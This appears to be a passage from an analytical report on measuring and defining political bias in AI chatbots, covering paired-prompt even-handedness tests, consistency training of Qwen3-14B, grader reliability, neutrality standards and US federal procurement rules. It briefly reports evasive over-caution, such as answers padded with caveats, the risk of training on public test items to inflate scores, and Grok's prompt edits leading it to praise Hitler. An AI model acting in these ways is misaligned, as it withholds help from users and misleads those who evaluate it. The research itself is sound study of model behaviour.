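- *Sentiment consistency* compares the two texts. A judge looks for 38 techniques, such as cherry-picked evidence or caveats on one side only, and decides whether the pair shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
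- *Helpfulness consistency* rates each text separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful, and averages the ratings.

The second name is misleading because a model that fully helped the left and refused the right would get the same average as one that half-helped everyone. The average is useful for detecting evasion, since a model that fills every answer with caveats treats both sides alike but helps neither.

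The training uses about 500 prompts for each goal. For a sentiment topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning text as anchors. The model being trained, Alibaba's small Qwen3-14B, writes its own answer, and Gemini places it between the anchors on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is the midpoint. The reward is highest at 3 and falls on both sides. The program then multiplies this reward by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer gets a low reward even if it is balanced. With invented numbers, a perfectly balanced but evasive answer might get 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and a useful answer slightly off centre 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. For the other prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness.

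Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge the results, a different model from the one that had supplied the rewards. They also ran Anthropic's public test on the same models.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
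| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Some of the improvement in the first two columns was to be expected, since the researchers trained the model on the qualities they then measured. The last column is better evidence, because Anthropic's requests are worded quite differently. It is also a reason for caution about high scores, since about 1,000 prompts took a small model from 82% to 98%, so a company can reach 98% without much effort.

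Scores in the same table depend heavily on how strict the grader is. GPT-5.5 passes nine in ten pairs on Anthropic's test but scores only 38% for sentiment consistency. Anthropic had predicted that fewer models would pass as a test compared more qualities.

Phan and colleagues also tested whether a system prompt could make a model treat mirrored requests more equally without training, using the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness fell about as much, so the average hardly changed. The model seems to have become more balanced partly by becoming more cautious.

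The researchers acknowledge that the training has a weakness, because the midpoint depends on the anchors. If Gemini's right-leaning texts are milder than its left-leaning ones, the model learns a "balance" that is off centre. Nobody has yet tried anchors written and labelled by people.

### Models as graders

Hall's objection in *AI's Political Architecture* to companies grading their own models covers two separate problems. A company might favour its own product, and any language model used as a grader might share the blind spots of the model it grades.

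The evidence that Claude favours itself as a grader is weak. In Anthropic's first published comparison, Claude graded two competitors slightly above itself. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders' even-handedness scores for the models correlated at 0.86. The graders disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely described the issue as complex, or in which one side got clearly deeper arguments. Claude failed those pairs. Llama's score of 66% therefore partly reflects a strict grader, though most people would probably prefer strict grading for the essays for and against voter ID.

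Shared blind spots are harder to rule out. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual pairs, but graders often agree by chance when most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Anthropic reports that human graders agreed only 85% of the time on a similar task. That suggests models are more consistent than people, but consistent graders can all make the same mistake. Addressing Hall's objection would require comparing models and people on the same pairs.

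A grader with a political lean could distort the score in either direction. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues examined preferred left-leaning statements. A grader with that preference would pick the left-wing essay when the two were equally good, so a model tuned until this grader rated both essays equally would write slightly better essays for the right. But a grader that treated left-wing vocabulary as neutral would make the opposite error, because it would miss loaded language that favoured the left.

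Hall would like system cards to add ratings by users and independent organisations. An affordable way to do this would be to have Democrats and Republicans grade a few hundred of the same pairs, and to publish how often each group agreed with the model.

### What outsiders can check

Brookings complained that outsiders can't tell how the two companies developed their tests, whether a developer could game them, or whether anyone had audited them. This complaint is largely right about OpenAI's test. OpenAI has published sample questions, a simplified outline of the grader's instructions, and charts of the results, but Brookings found no way to reproduce the work from these.

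Anthropic has published all 1,350 pairs, the instructions for its graders and the scoring rules under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, and Phan and colleagues have used this material to rerun the test. Grok 4.3 got 53% in their rerun, although Anthropic had given Grok 4 a score of 96% six months earlier. The newer version may be less even-handed, or the set-up may have been different, since Anthropic had run Grok 4 with its system prompt.

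A developer can train its models on test questions that are public. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but everyone else then has to trust the developer. One solution would be for an independent body to write new pairs of requests each year, test every company's models on them, and then publish the pairs.

### Pairs that are not true mirrors

Suppose a user who wants voter ID laws asks for an essay arguing that voter impersonation decided the 2020 election, and an opponent asks for one arguing that some citizens have no ID. The second claim is true, but nobody has found anything close to enough impersonation to decide a presidential election. An honest model would correct the first user and help the second, so the pair would fail a test of equal treatment.

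The mismatch can also go the other way. An opponent might ask for an essay on how ID laws have kept millions from voting, when studies have found little or no effect on overall turnout. In both cases, testers can fix the mismatch by removing the factual claim from the request and asking only for the case for or against the law. Factual questions that divide the parties need the separate test described in the previous section.

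OpenAI's sample questions show how easily test questions can include inaccurate premises. Its "conservative neutral" question about the border asks for the biggest costs of "an open US border with Mexico", which the United States does not have. The liberal counterpart asks why conservatives oppose immigrants from the southern border, though many conservatives object only to illegal immigration. A good answer should question both premises. OpenAI allows for this, because its grader is supposed to penalise a model for dismissing a user's view only when the model goes beyond factual disagreement.

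Anthropic's test has a subtler version of the problem. Some of its prompts are requests for research that supports a position, and the grader compares the two answers for thoroughness and accuracy. If the research mostly supports one side, honest answers will be unequal. A model could pass by padding the weaker case or omitting good studies from the stronger one, but either would make its answers worse. This matters little for questions that depend largely on values, such as whether to require ID, but it is a reason not to treat 100% as the ideal score.

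Phan and colleagues also had to decide which topics are counterparts. They paired Christianity with Islam as its counterpart on the left, although many devout Muslims are socially conservative, and Christians are a majority in the United States while Muslims are a small minority. GPT-5.5 clearly treated the two religions differently, but that amounts to favouring the left only if the pairing is right.

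### Even-handed models that still lean

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 94%, 89% and 66% on Anthropic's test. Yet all three leaned left in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, and they leaned by about the same amount on the survey questions that divide the parties most.

The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A request for an essay against voter ID laws specifies which side to take, so the essay reveals little about the model's own tendency, whereas a quiz leaves the choice to the model. Similarly, a civil servant can write equally good briefs for ministers of either party and still always vote for the same party.

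Even the opinion questions in Anthropic's test may not reveal a lean. Suppose the model answers "yes" when one user asks whether it would support easier access to abortion, and "no" when another asks whether it would support tighter limits. Both answers are liberal, but the grader compares their evidence and persuasiveness, so the pair might pass if the model argues both equally well.

Consistency training also had a clearer effect on how the model treated the two sides than on which policies it preferred. When Phan and colleagues had Qwen choose between policy proposals, its preferences were somewhat more centrist after training but stayed in the same range as before.

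Models can show a very strong preference when forced to choose. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes a test by the research studio Convovo. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

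A commenter on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* argues that such forced choices expose a model's underlying tendencies, and that what matters in real conversations is how well the model compensates for them. Usage figures partly support this. In Anthropic's sample of 250,000 conversations, only about 0.01% of those in the United States included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. But people asking such questions don't tell the model which side to take, as they do when they request an essay arguing for one side, so a model that scores high on paired essays may still give them an unbalanced answer.

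## What would make a lean a bias

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 lean left on political quizzes, but both respond similarly to most mirrored requests from the left and the right. Whether that makes them biased depends on the standard. They mostly meet the standard that a model should help both sides equally well, but not the standard that it should answer as the average American would.

Someone who calls a model biased should therefore name the standard, but many writers don't. Neuman and colleagues found twelve papers on the politics of language models, eleven of which used "bias" in the title or abstract. They object that the word suggests prejudiced or distorted thinking, when a model may simply give some principles more weight than others. The objection is much weaker once a writer names the standard, because "biased" then means only that the answers consistently differ from that standard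 in one direction.

### One answer, six standards

Suppose a model tells anyone who asks that the state should not execute murderers. Americans still argue about this. Germany abolished the death penalty in its 1949 constitution, and restoring it is not a serious issue in German politics.

On an American quiz that runs from −2 (abolish the death penalty) to +2 (keep it), an answer favoring abolition scores −2, the furthest left score. A German who took the same quiz in translation would get the same score for an opinion that is ordinary in Germany. The middle also depends on how the statement is worded. Someone who would execute terrorists but no other murderers falls on the right by agreeing that "the death penalty is sometimes justified" and on the left by disagreeing that "murderers should face the death penalty".

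If the standard is national public opinion, whether the model's opposition to the death penalty counts as a bias in America depends on the poll. The model disagrees with two-thirds of the country by Pew's figures, but Gallup found a nearly even split (49% to 45%). Matching the public could mean either always giving the most common answer or giving each answer as often as the public does. By Gallup's figures, the second would mean opposing executions almost half the time. In Germany, where most people reject the death penalty, a model that always opposed it would at least match the majority.

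The choice between these two standards may matter less when lean is averaged over many issues. Neuman and colleagues had seven models fill in a dozen established political scales and also estimate how a typical politically active American would answer. The models' lean was almost the same measured from those estimates as from the middle of the scales. On one of the scales, a ten-question index from Pew, the American average has long been near zero, the middle of the scale, so the two standards roughly coincide. But the models themselves supplied the estimates of how Americans would answer, and two standards that agree on average can still differ sharply on a single issue such as the death penalty.

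Averaging the parties gives each one the same weight, whatever its size. The midpoint between Republicans and Democrats is 67.5% in favour of the death penalty in Pew's figures (84% and 51%) and 56.5% in Gallup's for 2025 (81% and 32%). The model is to the left of both. These are voters' opinions, though, and a party's programme may differ. Germany's main governing parties accept abolition, so the model would be close to the average there. With many parties, someone also has to decide whether a small extreme party counts as much as a large one.

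Experts can settle only the factual part of a political question. An answer that opposes the death penalty "because it does not deter murder" goes beyond what the research supports, whether the user is in Berlin or Texas. Even if nearly all criminologists opposed executions on moral grounds, their view would still be a value judgment.

Equal treatment can't be judged from one answer, because the test compares two. It works the same way in both countries.

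Users can also judge whether a lean is a bias. American readers placed the Alibaba model's argument for abolition well to the left. Nobody has asked Germans, but they would probably see less slant in it.

| Standard | Verdict in the United States | Verdict in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of an American quiz | Far left | Far left |
| National public opinion | Left by Pew's figures, slightly left by Gallup's | With the majority |
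| Average of the parties | Left | Close to the average |
| Expert consensus | None on abolition itself | None on abolition itself |
| Equal treatment | Depends on the mirrored request | Depends on the mirrored request |
| Users' judgment | Left | Probably little slant (untested) |

A company that sells one model in both countries can't match national opinion in both with a single answer, so it would have to vary the answer by country or stop giving one. Public opinion is useful for describing where a model stands, but it is also a strange target for a model because majorities can be wrong. For factual questions, the evidence is the obvious standard. For value questions, equal treatment has the advantage of not changing from country to country or after a new poll, but it needs a further rule about when a model should offer an opinion.

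Whichever standard researchers choose, they should name it before they see the results. Otherwise a model's critics and its maker can each pick a standard that gives the result they want.

### The case that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model could be fully neutral, where "neutral" means favouring no political viewpoint over another. Their argument is partly philosophical: the idea of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. They argue that the middle of the political spectrum isn't neutral either, because moderates have opinions too, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, since its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.

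People choose a model's training text and write the guidelines for those who rate its answers, and their choices can introduce a slant at either step. Its answers also vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average could still give a particular user a slanted answer.

A model that describes what abolitionists, moderates and supporters of the death penalty believe has not adopted the moderate view, even though moderates also take a position. Random slips in both directions are errors but not a bias, because they are not a systematic departure from anything. The point about values is harder to answer. Someone who thinks certain opinions should never get a hearing will not accept a fair summary of them as neutral. But Fisher and colleagues concede that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance.

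They also doubt that neutrality is always desirable. Neutrality leaves people free to make up their own minds, and it makes sense when nobody can be sure which view is best. But users often prefer a model that agrees with them, and a complete account of every view can be too long to be useful. If one side's sources are less reliable, giving both sides equal space can make an answer less accurate.

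The paper proposes eight ways to approximate full neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and the last to all the AI systems on the market. The table shows each one applied to a question about the death penalty.

| Technique | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as which states have the death penalty | The fact may confuse, or look like an endorsement |
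| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable positions | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | An opinion, labelled as one | A labelled opinion can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everyone else | It ignores the user's circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's own views | It reinforces those views |
| System transparency | A published account of the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
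| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different leanings | The models contradict one another |

Fisher and colleagues rate the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none passes on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control.

Two of the techniques contradict each other. Uniform neutrality, as Fisher and colleagues define it, requires a model to give nearly the same answer to a question regardless of what information it has about the user. Reflective neutrality requires the answer to change with the user's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel found that GPT-5 gave Republicans mostly Republican answers, which violates uniform neutrality but comes close to satisfying reflective neutrality. It seems odd to call reflective neutrality neutral at all, since users learn nothing about the other side from a model that agrees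 with them about politics.

The definition of neutrality through diversity only requires the variance of the models' answers, a measure of how widely they are spread, to exceed some threshold. But variance doesn't depend on the average. Three models at −1.0, −0.6 and −0.2 on a left–right scale have the same variance as three at −0.4, 0 and +0.4, although the first three are all on the left. The definition would also need a condition on the models' average position.

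Fisher and colleagues gave several LLMs 3,000 prompts asking for political opinions, to see which techniques the models already used. GPT-4o set out several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers. Llama 3.3 took a side without labelling it as an opinion in 8.1% of its answers, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 20.8%. GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own, and its classifications agreed with human judgment on 75% of the answers checked, which numbered only 15 per set of questions. The exact ranking is therefore doubtful, and the models are now old.

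### Comparing degrees of slant

Fisher and colleagues don't think companies should give up on neutrality. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". An answer with three arguments for abolition and none against it is more one-sided than an answer with three for and two against, even if nobody can write a perfectly balanced one.

People can often agree on which of two models is more slanted while disagreeing about where neutral is. In the Stanford-Dartmouth study, readers gave OpenAI's o3 a score of −0.17 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −0.02. Gemini is the more slanted of the two only if neutral lies to the left of −0.095, the midpoint between their scores. A critic who thinks American readers are a little too conservative, and would put neutral at −0.05, still has to accept that o3 is more slanted.

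Models can be ranked by bias when they are scored on one scale. But if one model treats mirrored requests more equally and another is closer to public opinion, no further measurement can establish which is less biased overall, because that depends on which standard matters more.

### Whether giving both sides is neutral

Giving a fair summary of both sides of a value question means taking the position that the question is open and that these are the views worth hearing, even though many people would accept the summary as neutral. Few people would object to such a summary of the death penalty debate in America, but in Germany it would present as open a question that is considered settled there.

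To take an extreme case, suppose a user asks whether a powerful country may conquer a weaker neighbour for its minerals. A model could give one paragraph to the strategic benefits and another to the rights of the people who live there. That answer would be balanced in form, but it would present conquest as an option reasonable people might consider, although international law forbids it. Most people would want the model to explain why governments do such things without treating the case for conquest as being as good as the case against it.

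Gemini's reply to a question about Adolf Hitler and Elon Musk in February 2024 failed in this way because it took no side. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes a screenshot in which Gemini wrote that it was "not possible to say definitively who negatively impacted society more". The Wall Street Journal tried the question in the paid version a few days later and could not reproduce the answer. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised structural changes while dealing with several such embarrassments, most of them about race.

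Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism" and try to avoid it by limiting the summary to reasonable viewpoints. They take the term "reasonable" from the political philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left it vague. Making it precise means choosing a standard again. For example, the 30% threshold for "fringe" questions in the rerun of the Washington Post's test is based on American public opinion and would give different results in Germany. A rule based on evidence would exclude false claims but wouldn't determine which moral views to include.

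Balance can also make the news harder to follow. Writing for Forum AI, Andrew Hall describes testing chatbots on the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in early 2026. He found that most answers were measured, but that some put so much emphasis on covering every side that a user might not learn what was going on.

### The federal standard

President Trump's July 2025 order made neutrality a standard in government policy. At the signing, he complained of "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is more measured. It covers what federal agencies buy and does not regulate the private market.

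Agencies may buy only models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

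The order's broad definition of DEI includes discriminating by race or sex, distorting facts about either, and manipulating how often different groups appear in a model's output. It also includes the "incorporation" of critical race theory (which treats racism as built into laws and institutions), transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality (the idea that disadvantages such as race and sex compound each other) and systemic racism. These concepts are all associated with the left, and the order gives no example from the right.

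Supporters of the order can reply that its examples reflect what had gone wrong. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and another that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. If the second example is accurate, that model failed a test of equal treatment. Still, naming only one side's dogmas in a standard of neutrality encourages officials to look only for those.

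Two exceptions weaken the neutrality principle. It forbids developers only from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments, so an unintended lean may comply. It also allows intentional partisan judgments if the user asked for them or can readily find out about them, and vendors can meet the second condition by disclosing the system prompt or other documents. In Fisher and colleagues' terms, the order accepts system transparency as a substitute for neutrality.

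*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued it in December as memorandum M-26-04. He repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must request a usage policy, a technical summary of the model, guides for users and a way to report bad outputs. They can also ask for the system prompt or the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. Vought named no reference point and set no pass mark, so an agency that learns a model is even-handed on 89% of pairs has no rule for deciding whether that is enough.

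Agencies have since written quite different standards into their contracts:

- The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a strict clause early in 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) again named DEI as a dogma and dropped the exception for disclosed judgments. It also let the government test models with benchmarks that it need not reveal.
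- In May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defined neutrality as not systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This covers leans that nobody intended. Contractors must test for them, with paired prompts where feasible, and the department can withhold payment if they don't fix a breach.
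- In late September, the GSA issued a much milder clause, effective from October 19. As Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports, the ban on partisan judgments has gone, and contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content".
- In October, the Pentagon issued templates for its own contracts. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, compliance with the two principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to its needs.

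A model with an unintended left lean could therefore satisfy the GSA's current clause and breach the Energy Department's.

### Where truth and neutrality conflict

The Energy Department's wording shows how the two principles can conflict. The claim that vaccines cause autism is a viewpoint. A model that corrects the claim by default disfavours that viewpoint, but leaving it uncorrected would fail the requirement to seek the truth. Officials would presumably not punish the correction, but the clause has no rule for which principle comes first.

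The concepts in Trump's order raise a similar problem, because several of them mix findings with interpretation. Researchers have sent American employers matched job applications under different names and found that those with distinctively Black names got fewer replies on average. A truthful model has to report this if someone asks whether employers discriminate, but an official could regard the answer as "incorporating" systemic racism. A model that attributes every gap between racial groups to racism, however, presents a disputed theory as fact and breaks both principles. Sensibly read, the order lets a model describe the evidence and the theory but not endorse the theory, though its wording doesn't guarantee that officials will read it this way.

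Hall, whose work for Forum AI gives him a stake in outside testing, calls Vought's guidance a reasonable start. He thinks the government should set ground rules but not judge individual answers, because judging them would lead to the state control of information that the First Amendment exists to prevent. The order's own defence is the narrower one that any buyer can decide what to buy and that the government should not pay for inaccurate products.

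Critics disagree about whether the rules are too weak or too strict. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. Contractors complained that they could not comply with the GSA's draft. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that many of them resell models other companies built, and that one trade group told the GSA such contractors generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality". For military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, and a respondent in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asks what objectivity would mean in judging an enemy's intentions.

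Officials could also use a vague standard to punish companies for something else. When the administration cut Anthropic off from federal contracts in early 2026, the dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, but Hegseth justified the decision partly by promising AI that would not be "woke". A judge later ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Although the ruling concerned the ban on Anthropic, not Trump's order on neutrality, it gives companies a reason to want a standard with a definite test.

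### Does bias require intent?

A model, like a thermometer, can be biased without anyone meaning it to be, and its users get the same answers either way.

Intent matters for blame, and for predicting what the developer will do next. A developer who discovers an accidental lean will probably try to correct it, while one who introduced it deliberately will not. Trump's order is mainly about blame, which is why it focuses on what developers do "intentionally". Under that wording, the order would do little for a conservative who gets left-leaning answers from a model that nobody tilted on purpose.

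### What the evidence shows about causes

Models from rival companies in the United States, France and China lean left on most quizzes. Chatbots from Gab and Truth Social, whose owners want the opposite, also lean left on some tests. A shared cause is much more likely than each company separately deciding to favour the left. That cause could be similar training text, similar tuning, or training on text written by another company's model.

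Neuman and colleagues suggest four shared causes. The training text comes disproportionately from educated, urban and Western writers. Raters follow guidelines that reward inclusive language. Models also learn from academic ethics, which is mostly about harm and fairness. Companies tune models to avoid public backlash, and appeals to authority or purity are more likely to provoke it. All four are plausible, but Neuman and colleagues rely partly on the models' explanations of their own answers, which are weak evidence.

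Comparing a base model with its tuned version gives better evidence. Neuman and colleagues report that tuning generally increased the liberal lean, both in how the models described themselves and in how they answered test questions. This agrees with Santurkar and colleagues' result for older models and Ceron and colleagues' for OLMo 3. Some of the apparent effect may arise only because tuned models can take a quiz properly, while base models often answer almost at random.

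Tuning also combines several influences, including the raters' opinions, the company's guidelines and the example answers. Researchers could separate these influences by tuning copies of one base model with conservative and liberal raters under the same guidelines, and then with the same raters under different guidelines. If the raters made little difference, the guidelines would be the more likely cause, and those are easier to change.

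Deliberate edits are easier to trace, and Grok's are the best documented. In February 2025, users found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and blamed an employee. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts. In July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI deleted the instruction. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) cites the July episode as an example of political bias.

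These edits show that a few words can change a model's politics, though not always as intended. The New York Times found that Grok shifted right between its May and July versions, which suggests a wider effect. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between companies because it follows one product over two months, while its owner was publicly complaining about particular answers. Yet the July prompt would probably have met the disclosure condition in Trump's order, since it was public.

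### Unchosen, tolerated and designed leans

A lean can be one that nobody chose, one that a company knows about and leaves in place, or one that it deliberately builds.

The evidence that developers didn't choose the lean is strongest for Arya and Truth Search, whose left-leaning answers went against their makers' wishes. Grok's left-leaning answers before July 2025 are also evidence, since Musk publicly objected to some of them. In mainstream models, the lean most likely also began without developers choosing it, but that doesn't explain why it is still there.

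A company tolerates a lean if it knows about it and could reduce it with reasonable effort, but doesn't. OpenAI has known since at least May 2025 that readers saw a left slant in its models, and the study that found this also showed that one sentence of instructions could reduce it. In the Post's test a year later, most of GPT-5.5's short answers still gave only the left's arguments. It seems fair to say that OpenAI tolerated this lean, though the company disputes the Post's result and had been working on the faults measured by its own test, which are not the same as a lean. The case against Anthropic is weaker, because Claude's lean in written answers is smaller and the company trains it for equal treatment, though its models still leaned left on quizzes. After the embarrassments of 2024, Gemini became the most balanced of the six chatbots in the Post's test, which makes it harder to argue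 that companies can do nothing about a lean.

The best-documented designed leans are on the right. Gab announced that it wanted Arya to lean right, though it largely failed to achieve this, and xAI changed Grok's instructions and answers in the direction that Musk wanted. There is little evidence of a designed left lean in a major American chatbot. The nearest case is the images Gemini generated in 2024, but nothing shows that Google meant them to help a party.

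Tuning for harmlessness is harder to classify. A company that trains a model to avoid offence and unfairness may foresee that its answers will please liberals more than conservatives, without wanting that result. Tests of the finished model can't distinguish this side effect from a political aim, because both produce the same answers. The guidelines companies give their raters, and the discussions behind them, would be much better evidence.
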